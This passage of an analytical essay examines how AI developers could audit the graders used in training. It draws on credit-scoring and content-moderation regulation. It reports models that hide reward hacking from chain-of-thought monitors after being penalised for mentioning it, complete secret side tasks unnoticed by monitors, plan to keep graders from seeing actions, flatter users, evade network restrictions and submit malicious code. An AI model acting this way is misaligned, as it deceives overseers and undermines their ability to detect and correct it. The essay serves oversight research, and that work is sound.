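The user trial was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI's trials measure, among other things, the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward signal used. If people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, training will produce more of it and the trial results will improve. The expert testers' impressions were more independent evidence.

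OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some users opt in to early versions, and announce even subtle updates. These measures all apply to the finished model, and none requires staff to test a new reward signal before training with it, although OpenAI did promise in its first, shorter statement to refine its "core training techniques".

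### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Anyone using ChatGPT could see the goblins and the flattery, but it is much harder to notice that a grader has been reading the model's chain of thought, which can teach the model to hide bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes readable reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee models, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that they accidentally exposed reasoning to a reward.

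In December 2025 Anthropic amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. Four months later, in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed that model's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reasoning also reached reward models (known as preference models). The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

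The statement about Opus 4.5 may well have been accurate, but it described a practice, and an auditor would need evidence that the training software enforced it.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. Redwood admits it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic, but the error affected three models,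 which would be hard to explain if someone had routinely read what the graders received.

Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In a test where models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Both the error and the model's greater ability could have contributed to the increase, and separating their effects would require a copy of the model trained without the error. In a more reassuring test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer, which suggests that it was not hiding information in the exact wording.

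According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered that graders had seen its models' reasoning by building software to detect this and scanning past training runs. OpenAI had invited the outside review by sharing a draft of its findings. Graders had seen the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. This had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect on that measure. These checks make a large effect unlikely, but they could miss a rare one. If a model had mentioned a dangerous aim in one of every thousand affected attempts and then learned not to, the averages would barely have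 moved.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a measurable effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
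| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported that cheating had fallen by more than half, although the solutions suggested that it had increased.

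The result means that a developer cannot treat fewer mentions of cheating as evidence of less cheating until it has checked what its graders could see. It doesn't establish what happened to the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, because the exposure there affected a small part of training, and a grader that can read the reasoning may largely ignore it.

### How many grader inputs to read

An auditor can look for this fault by reading the exact text that the software sent to each grader. If a fault affects a share *p* of the records and the auditor reads *n* of them at random, the chance of missing it entirely is

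(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Redwood Research suggests that 100 samples would probably have been enough to catch Anthropic's 8% fault. The chance of missing it in 100 samples is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 0.02%, but catching rarer faults would require reading far more samples.

| Fault | Share affected | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
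| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Anthropic, earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

The number of samples in the last row is a minimum, because the true share was below 0.01%. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises the fault every time. Redwood points out that someone has to tell the reader that graders should not see the reasoning, a rule that may not have been clear at Anthropic. If readers recognised only half of the affected records, finding the 8% fault with 95% confidence would take 74 samples instead of 36.

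An auditor who knows where faults tend to occur doesn't have to read 30,000 records. Anthropic's larger error was confined to a few kinds of task. Training software typically runs each kind of task in its own environment, which includes the code that calculates the reward. If a mistake in that code exposes the reasoning in every episode, the auditor can find it by reading one record from that environment, however rarely the environment appears in training. A run with 2,000 environments would then require 2,000 records, or perhaps a few times that many if the mistake occurred only intermittently.

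Redwood also suggests extra checks on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all records, all in the last 1% of the run. Then 1% of the records from that period would be faulty, and about 300 samples from it would give a 95% chance of finding a faulty record.

Software can do much of this work. Redwood proposes taking completed attempts, changing only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. If a grader's scores vary slightly from run to run, the auditor needs to score both versions several times to distinguish a real effect from noise. The test may still miss a grader that receives the reasoning but is seldom affected by it, which could describe the graders at OpenAI. A simpler test is to insert a unique code into the reasoning and search every grader's input for it. This detects exposure whether or not it affects the score,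 and the developer can run it before training starts, when there are no records to sample.

### Whether testing the finished model is enough

An auditor with a limited budget might reasonably skip the graders and test only the finished model. Customers encounter only the model's behaviour, and behavioural tests don't require access to trade secrets. If a faulty grader has no effect on what the model does, it is hard to say whom it has harmed.

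The goblins and the flattery partly support this view, because users and staff found both by using ChatGPT. The Nerdy grader might well have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Experts would have checked whether it could recognise a playful, knowledgeable answer, and few would have thought to count mentions of goblins.

But behavioural tests mainly find what their designers thought to look for. OpenAI released the flattering update without testing it for sycophancy, and it first counted its model's mentions of goblins because a researcher happened to have seen some. More recent tests have missed worse behaviour. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour and renewed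 its efforts to fix or remove the training environments that reward it.

Behaviour alone also doesn't reveal the cause of a fault, and the repair depends on the cause. When OpenAI found the goblins concentrated in one personality, either the personality's instructions or its reward could have explained them. If the instructions had been the only cause, retiring the personality would have solved the problem. The comparison of rewards pointed to training, so OpenAI also had to remove a reward and clean its data. The instruction it added to Codex only suppresses the habit in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the habit back.

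Faults that change the model's reasoning are the strongest reason to inspect graders, because they can weaken the behavioural tests themselves. Auditors read a model's reasoning partly to check whether it behaved well for good reasons. If training has taught the model to leave out incriminating thoughts, its transcripts will look better, but auditors will learn less from them. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found a few training episodes in which the model considered how a grader would score its work without writing this down. In one, it considered how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Anthropic does not link these episodes to the 8% error, but someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed them.

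Monitoring behaviour during training has a similar gap. Anthropic's automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training was sensitive enough to find attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. But a transcript records what the model did, and doesn't necessarily show which parts of it the reward code could read.

A monitor may also share the grader's weaknesses. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, and that part reliably caught about 90% of them. One example it did not reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it. The answer contained no visible trick, so someone had to check the grader's verdict against the correct answer to detect the fault.

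Inspecting graders isn't enough either. The flattering update probably came from a combination of changes, which examining each grader separately could have missed. GPT-5.5 could have picked up creature words from its training examples even if its own graders had been sound. Redwood Research warns that a model's reasoning can also become less informative because the model learned from an earlier model's outputs, or because rewards for its visible answers affected how it reasons. Either effect could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental exposure, and checking grader inputs would find neither.

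When a released model has a fault, the auditor should first measure how often the behaviour occurs in each version, product and setting. The auditor should then compare how each grader scored training answers with and without the behaviour, and afterwards search the examples that later models learned from. If the fault is serious, the developer should retrain a smaller model or repeat part of the run without the suspected reward. What information graders can access should be checked before anyone complains, because users cannot notice a fault there.

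All of this depends on what the developer has kept. Besides the records of the graders themselves, the auditor needs the training answers, the exact input to every grader, and each grader's separate score. The developer should also record which later models trained on those answers, and keep everything for as long as any of those models is in use. Otherwise, an investigator looking into GPT-5.5's goblin habit might find nothing wrong with its graders and never learn that the habit began with a reward for an earlier model's personality.

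## What credit scoring rules require of a scoring model

Lenders faced a version of this problem long before AI developers did. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan. The borrower cannot see how the scoring model works, the company that built it wants to keep the method secret, and one flaw can affect millions of decisions. Legislators, bank supervisors and courts have spent fifty years writing rules for credit scores, and a developer could apply several of them to a training grader with little change.

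The first US rules addressed discrimination. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status in 1974 and added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds two years later. Rules on accuracy came mostly from bank supervisors, who worried about losses from faulty models, and later from the agency that oversees the mortgage market. In the European Union, people's rights over their credit scores come mainly from data protection law.

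### Regulation B and the duty to revalidate

Regulation B, which implements the 1974 Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. According to the Federal Reserve (2010), such a system must be based on data that compare creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonable period. It must serve a legitimate business purpose, such as reducing bad debts, and its builders must use accepted statistical methods to develop and validate it. The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it if its predictions have become less accurate.

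BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* points out that the definition matters only if the system takes the applicant's age into account. A system that ignores age can fail to meet the definition and still be legal. Age is the only protected characteristic that a score may use, and the system must be validated to use it.

This kind of rule is easy to enforce because the company that wants the privilege has to produce the evidence. A regulator could similarly let a developer advertise a model for medical use only if the developer had validated the graders behind its medical answers. But a developer that never asked for permission would not have to validate its graders, even though its model might answer just as many medical questions.

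From 1977, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group without a legitimate justification. The official commentary applied this test to the factors in scoring systems. In April 2026 the CFPB removed it, concluding that the 1974 Act does not authorise such claims. The Supreme Court has allowed these claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the change matters most for credit unrelated to housing.

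Auditors of AI judges should keep the effects test even if it no longer applies in lending. A judge can mark down answers to people who write in dialect without anyone at the developer intending it. An auditor looking only for intent would miss this fault, which comparing scores across dialects would reveal.

### Independent validation inside a bank

The best precedent for a developer's own checks is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with incentives to find a model's faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to get the model changed. OpenAI's expert testers lacked that influence when they had doubts about the flattering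 GPT-4o update.

Under the guidance, validators review a model's design and data, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes. This comparison includes back-testing on data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. A bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until they are fixed, except under very tight limits. It should review every model at least once a year and validate any material change. When it adjusts a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes.

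Banks should also track overrides, cases where staff ignore or alter a model's output. Frequent overrides often mean the model needs revision. StepFun's engineers did something similar when they converted their judge's three verdicts into two. A developer that logged every such correction could identify its weakest graders early.

The guidance warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A team training an AI model is in this position, because a rising reward looks like success. Validators should therefore have no stake in whether a grader is approved, so a developer would need to keep their pay and promotion independent of the launch date. Engineers can still do some of the testing, as long as an independent person reviews it critically and does further checks.

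A bank should also put someone in charge of a single inventory of all its models, including those in development and those recently retired. Each entry includes the model's purpose, the limits on its use, its inputs and any other models that supply them. It also includes the names of the people responsible for developing and validating the model, and how long the model should remain valid. Any variant that needs separate validation gets its own entry. Internal auditors check that the inventory is accurate and complete.

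The grader record described earlier should include a named validator and an expiry date, both borrowed from credit scoring. Making one person responsible for the whole list might also have helped Anthropic catch the error that exposed its models' reasoning to reward code.

Banks often buy models whose code they cannot see, and the guidance requires them to validate those too. They can change the inputs slightly and see how the output changes, compare the model with alternatives, and check its predictions against their own customers' behaviour. They should also plan for what to do if the seller withdraws the product. A developer that rents a rival's model as a judge could do all of this without seeing the model's weights.

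On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced this guidance with a much weaker version. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and validation but drops the annual review. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

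The new guidance would cover very few graders, even if a bank were training its own chatbot. It excludes generative AI and deterministic rules, so most judges and ordinary checkers would fall outside it. Only a reward model might qualify. The 2011 definition was broader and included statistical methods that turned qualitative inputs into numbers, which fairly describes a judge scoring an essay.

Examiners have nevertheless begun asking about banks' AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's June article *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

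In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for generative systems, including those that make credit decisions. It suggests ranking systems more by the consequences of failure, the authority they have and the degree of human oversight than by technical sophistication. A developer could rank its graders the same way, in which case a simple checker for answers about self-harm would get more attention than a complex judge of poems. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements. ("Super Intelligence" is the OCC's current term for AI.) Banks may also vary how independent their validation is for each use.

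### Approving a score for the mortgage market

The strictest US procedure applies to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders. Under a 2018 law, if they require a credit score, they must first validate and approve the model that produces it. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), set out the process in the Federal Register (2019). Each company publishes its criteria and checks that each application for approval is complete. It then tests the score, first alone and then within its own systems, and proposes a decision for the FHFA to review.

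The FHFA says that passing the first round of testing does not mean it endorses a credit score. The equivalent for an AI judge is to test it against experts, then test a model trained with it.

The FHFA considers a score accurate if it correctly ranks borrowers by their risk of default. After the initial round of applications, a new score must also rank them more accurately than the score already in use. Commenters on the rule warned of a known bias that tends to make new scores seem more accurate than old ones even when they aren't.

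One likely cause is that the old score helped to choose the borrowers in the test. Suppose two scores are equally good, and each independently passes 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. A lender applies the old score to 1,000 people of each kind and lends to the 800 repayers and 200 defaulters who pass. Among these borrowers, the new score rejects 160 of the defaulters, while the old score rejects none because it has already passed them all.

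The same bias can affect a comparison between judges. A model trained with the old judge writes answers that this judge scores highly, some of them wrongly, so almost any new judge will look better on those answers. The auditor should also compare the judges on answers written before training and, if the budget allows, on answers from a model trained with the new judge.

#### Conflicts of interest

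The FHFA proposed that applicants certify their independence from any company that controlled the consumer data used to build and test their score. That would have been a serious obstacle for VantageScore, which belongs to the three national credit bureaus. After many commenters objected, the FHFA dropped the certification and instead told Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to consider how ownership affects competition.

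The applicant pays a fee, but Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac obtains the data and does the assessment, which makes the compromise easier to defend. AI graders have similar conflicts of interest. DeepSeek's model acts as its own judge, for example, and Scale AI's researchers measured the value of a kind of training data that the company sells. Such conflicts would matter less if someone else chose and labelled the test answers.

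#### Six years to the first new score

The FHFA's rule took effect in October 2019. In 2022 the agency approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 (Inman, 2026). At first, lenders were going to have to supply both for each loan (Freddie Mac, *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*). In July 2025 the plan changed to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the older Classic FICO. On 22 April 2026, FHFA announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were accepting VantageScore loans from approved lenders and that FICO 10T would follow (*Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, 2026).

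More than six years passed between the rule and the first use of a new score. Part of the delay came from the cost of changing systems across an industry, which a developer replacing one of its own graders would not face. Even so, engineers may edit a grader's rubric halfway through a training run, so a regulator could not approve each grader this way. It would have to approve the developer's validation process and inspect a sample of the graders.

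FICO, which sells the competing score, argues that lender choice will raise borrowers' costs or reduce Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's revenue. FICO has an interest in the outcome, but choice can inflate the scores that lenders report. Suppose two equally accurate scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. The higher score will overstate the borrower's quality by an average of 20 ÷ √π, or about 11 points. A lender that could pick the higher score for every loan would make its borrowers look safer even though their finances hadn't changed. An AI developer gets the same advantage if it runs two outside graders and reports whichever favours its model, so it should name the grader before seeing the scores.

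Fannie Mae (2026) also planned to publish FICO 10T scores for loans it acquired between April 2013 and September 2025. Outsiders could then compare those scores with the borrowers' repayment records. A developer could do something similar by keeping its AI judges' old verdicts and having experts label a sample of the judged answers years later.

### Reasons for a refusal

Under the 1974 Act and Regulation B, a US lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender has to name the cause, such as a short employment history or too much existing debt, and cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The CFPB's changes in April 2026 concerned other parts of the regulation.

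A rubric-based judge can meet this standard more easily than a reward model. In the warfarin example, it could report that answer C lost 4 points for leaving out the bleeding warning. That stated reason may be false, so the auditor can check it by adding the warning to answer C and asking for a new score. If the score barely changes, the missing warning was not the real reason for the lost points.

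European law also covers the company that calculates the score. In *SCHUFA*, decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of someone who had been refused a bank loan. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, argued that it had only supplied a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could avoid its duties by attributing the decision to the bank, which could not explain a score it had not calculated.

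The supplier of an AI judge is in a similar position, since training software acts on the judge's scores automatically. But the ruling applies to decisions that significantly affect a person, and the judge usually scores text, so the ruling does not make the supplier answerable to chatbot users.

#### Explanation and trade secrets

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled in February 2025 on trade secrecy, the objection that developers raise most often. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, the credit agency cited trade secrets.

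The court decided that the customer was entitled to understand which personal data the agency had used and how. The agency might satisfy the law by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. For a grader, this would be the same kind of test as adding the warning to answer C. It would not be enough for the agency to hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because most people would not understand either.

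Austrian law had generally denied access to an explanation that would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The authority or court may still side with the company.

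That procedure would suit safety rubrics, because a qualified outsider could check whether the secrecy was justified. But the ruling gives no formula for weighing the interests, and the procedure depends on the authority understanding what it receives. Reading a scorecard with twenty factors is much easier than reading 155,000 criteria and working out how a language model applies them.

### From credit scores to graders

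The table translates each rule into a possible duty for a developer. None of these rules currently applies to training graders as such.

| Credit rule | What it makes someone do | Counterpart for a training grader |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B definition | The lender validates a score that uses age, and revalidates it periodically | The developer validates a judge before it grades a sensitive subject, and again as the trained model's answers change |
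| Effects test, removed in 2026 | The lender justifies neutral factors that disadvantage a protected group | The developer compares scores and errors across dialects and groups |
| SR 11-7, replaced in 2026 | Independent staff validate each model, and the bank keeps an inventory | Staff outside the training team test each grader and can stop its use |
| FHFA approval | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac tests a score alone and then in its own systems | An independent tester compares the judge with experts, then examines a model trained with it |
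| Reasons for refusal | The lender names the principal reasons | The judge records which criteria lowered a score, and a validator confirms them by editing answers |
| *SCHUFA* | The credit bureau answers for a score that decides the outcome | The judge's supplier gives the auditor information about it |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The company shows its secrets to an authority or court | The developer shows confidential rubrics to an auditor or regulator |

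### Where the analogy fails

Lenders eventually find out whether their borrowers repaid. If a score predicts that 5% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and defaults are independent, the number of defaults should fall between about 457 and 543 in 95% of cases. If 800 default, the score was wrong. But no later event can show whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving person was suitably warm, so an auditor can only compare the AI judge's rating with people's ratings, using the agreement statistics described earlier.

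Some graders can be checked against outcomes. Code that passed its tests may fail in use, and a forecast turns out right or wrong. Developers should collect these results wherever they exist, because they don't depend on the judge or the experts. For models that a bank cannot back-test, the 2011 guidance sensibly advises the bank to pay closer attention to their limitations and make sure senior managers know about them.

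Graders are easier to check than credit scores in one respect. A lender rarely learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can miss a score's unfair rejections. An expert checking a grader can read the answers it rejected as easily as the ones it accepted.

Training also puts much more pressure on a judge than borrowers put on a credit score. Some borrowers learn to raise their scores without becoming safer customers, but they do it slowly and one at a time, whereas training adjusts the model after every round of answers. A judge that passes an annual review in January could be thoroughly exploited by February, so developers need to revalidate it during the training run.

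Banks have a stronger reason than AI developers to want accurate models. As the 2011 guidance points out, a bank ultimately bears the risk of its own models, and it loses money when a score overrates borrowers. A developer whose grader overrates flattery may gain users, at least for a while. A developer's internal validation team would therefore have less support from the company's commercial interests and need more protection from them.

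The other major difference is that a refused applicant knows about the refusal, has a reason to challenge it and can point out a mistake in the data. This gives lenders and regulators a steady supply of complaints. Nobody is told that a judge wrongly credited answer C, and a patient who reads an answer with no warning about bleeding may never learn that anything was missing. Complaints helped OpenAI find its goblins because the extra word was visible, but they are a poor way to find omissions.

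A developer also couldn't easily explain a particular answer to the patient by citing a grader's verdict, because the answer reflects thousands of updates from several graders and everything the model learned in pre-training. A grader's validators are best placed to use its reasons. Patients could use a short public account of what the graders reward in medical answers and what they tend to miss.

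### Evidence that the rules worked

The agencies have published little evidence on whether these rules made scores more accurate. The 2026 guidance cites fifteen years of supervisory experience but gives no figures and does not compare validated models with others. The FHFA has found Classic FICO to be a reasonable measure of default risk, but the mortgage industry had used that score for more than 12 years before the approval procedure existed, so the procedure cannot explain its accuracy. In April 2026, officials promoting the new scores forecast that they would predict better and help millions of people who pay rent on time to qualify for mortgages. If Fannie Mae releases its historical scores as planned, outsiders will be able to test whether the new scores predict better.

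The evidence required on fairness is no better. The FHFA requires applicants to certify that no factor in a score is based directly on, or "highly correlated solely with", a protected characteristic, but it does not require any particular test. A factor correlated with both race and income could pass, because its correlation is not solely with race. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must then assess the effects on fair lending, which is a better check, but the rule sets no maximum gap between groups.

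A rule for graders could avoid this uncertainty by requiring developers to measure the results of validation from the start. The 2011 guidance suggests how, since it treats changes to models as evidence that validators have influence. A developer could count the graders that its validators rejected or changed, and the serious faults that later turned up in graders they had approved. These counts would make it easy to spot a team that never rejected a grader even though faults kept appearing.

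## What content moderation rules require of a classifier

A moderation classifier is a program that reads a post and estimates how likely it is to break a social media platform's rules. Like an AI judge, it uses a written policy to score a huge number of cases that the policy's writers never saw. Lenders can compare a credit score with what the borrower later repays, but no later outcome shows whether a post broke the rules, so someone who knows the policy has to read the post to check the score. This makes moderation classifiers a closer precedent than credit scores for the AI judges that train models.

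The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates these classifiers in the EU. Platforms must report how often their automated moderation makes mistakes, give users reasons for removals and hear appeals. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also pay for an independent audit every year. The DSA has no rules specifically for training graders. Its audit rules mention chat functions based on language models, so an auditor could ask how a platform controls the risks of its own chatbot, but they don't mention whatever scored the chatbot's answers in training.

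### How a platform sets a threshold

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, and 10,000 of them break its rules. A classifier scores each post from 0 to 1, and the platform removes every post above a threshold. The table shows the results for an invented classifier.

| Threshold | Violations removed, of 10,000 | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
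| 0.9 | 6,000 | 300 | 95% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.7 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% | 90% | 99.0% |
| Remove nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 99.0% |

Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of violations the platform removed. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy links precision to users' freedom of expression and recall to their safety.

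Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 removes 2,000 more violations and 1,700 more innocent posts, which a platform might well accept for threats of violence. Lowering it again to 0.5 removes another 1,000 violations and 7,000 innocent posts, which makes sense only if missing a violation is at least seven times as bad as removing an innocent post. That may be true of child abuse images but is hardly true of nudity in a painting. The choice of threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake matters, which no statistic can settle.

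Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a classifier that removed nothing would be 99% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned about this soon after the EU adopted the DSA, which requires platforms to report "accuracy" but does not define it. They added that the law did not specify which data platforms should use to measure accuracy, or whose judgement should count as correct.

Training judges have thresholds too, although developers may not call them that. When StepFun's engineers reduced their judge's three verdicts to two, they had to decide whether a partially satisfied criterion earned credit. Giving credit lets more bad answers through, and withholding it penalises more good ones. (The two fields use "false positive" in opposite ways. In moderation it usually means an innocent post that the classifier flagged. For a grader it means a bad answer that the grader accepted, which corresponds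 to a missed violation.)

### The duty to report errors

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Most of the other figures the DSA requires are counts, such as the number of removals and complaints, which don't show whether the removals were right.

Davy traces this choice to what companies already published voluntarily. In a 2020 consultation, the European Commission asked them which statistics their reports included, and the list in its questionnaire closely resembles what the law now requires. A year earlier, experts commissioned by Facebook had asked the company to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, though it already used them internally.

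The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code that civil society groups first issued in 2018, asked platforms to publish figures on removals, notify the people affected and let them appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act made versions of all three compulsory.

Early reports under the DSA were hard to compare, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set standard templates, which platforms have had to use since July 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, and the largest platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. Reports must be published in a machine-readable format within two months of the end of each period and stay public for at least five years. The first reports using the templates were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's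 *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

The templates standardise the format of the figures much more than their meaning. Each platform chooses its own sample and its own way of deciding which removals were right, then describes the method in a text box of up to 5,000 characters. The instructions also specify recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall depends on the violations that the platform did not remove.

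### What eight platforms reported

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardised reports from eight large platforms. The table gives each platform's overall figures for the second half of 2025. The last column is an estimate of how much of the content behind each row broke the rules:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision).

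The formula assumes that a platform's three figures describe the same set of decisions. The ranges allow for rounding.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
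| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

YouTube's classifiers for user content were 98.9% accurate, but by YouTube's own figures they caught fewer than two of every thousand violations. If they had removed nothing, their accuracy would have been the same to one decimal place. The accuracy of Facebook's automated systems rounds to 100%, but they missed almost half of the violations.

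TikTok and YouTube were evidently measuring different things, so their figures don't show that TikTok's software is far better. If the estimates are right, about 1% of the content behind YouTube's figures broke the rules, compared with about 96% of the content behind TikTok's. The trade news site Global Dating Insights reports that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same figure TikTok gave for recall. TikTok may therefore have calculated the share of known violations that software handled alone. Real recall would also include violations that nobody found, and estimating those requires people to check a random sample of the posts left up.

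Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy cannot all describe the same decisions. Precision of 94% and recall of 95% would make accuracy at least 88%, even allowing for rounding, but Snapchat reported 84%. The mismatch may have an innocent explanation, such as averaging over several classifiers, but a reader still can't work out how often Snapchat's software is wrong.

The breakdown by language was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages and X covered seven, while Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. (Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn's report covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country.) Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of posts. A figure for Belgium, which has three official languages, can't show whether a classifier makes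 more mistakes in Dutch than in French.

### Reasons and appeals

Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or account must tell the user why. The explanation must include the facts, the law or rule the user broke, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Platforms also send a record of each decision to a public database. The eight platforms submitted about 630 million of these records for the second half of 2025.

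The records do not include the posts, so an outsider can't use them to check whether a decision was right, but can use them to check the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two sources for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, where the totals should match. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on user content, but the database had about 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, and the database had 150,000. X reported almost 21 million, and the database had none. Facebook's and Instagram's totals were much closer. These comparisons don't show which source is wrong, but an auditor can use them to decide where to start.

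Users can appeal a removal to the platform, and people who reported a post can appeal a decision to leave it up. These appeals are free and can reveal both kinds of mistake. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

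That doesn't mean platforms are wrong half the time, because people who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal, and 1,800 cases is a tiny number compared with hundreds of millions of decisions. Appeals are more useful for detecting changes. In Davy's example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in one quarter of late 2024. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more innocent posts. Davy could not calculate Meta's precision from these figures, because many people whose posts Meta wrongly removes never appeal.

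### The yearly audit

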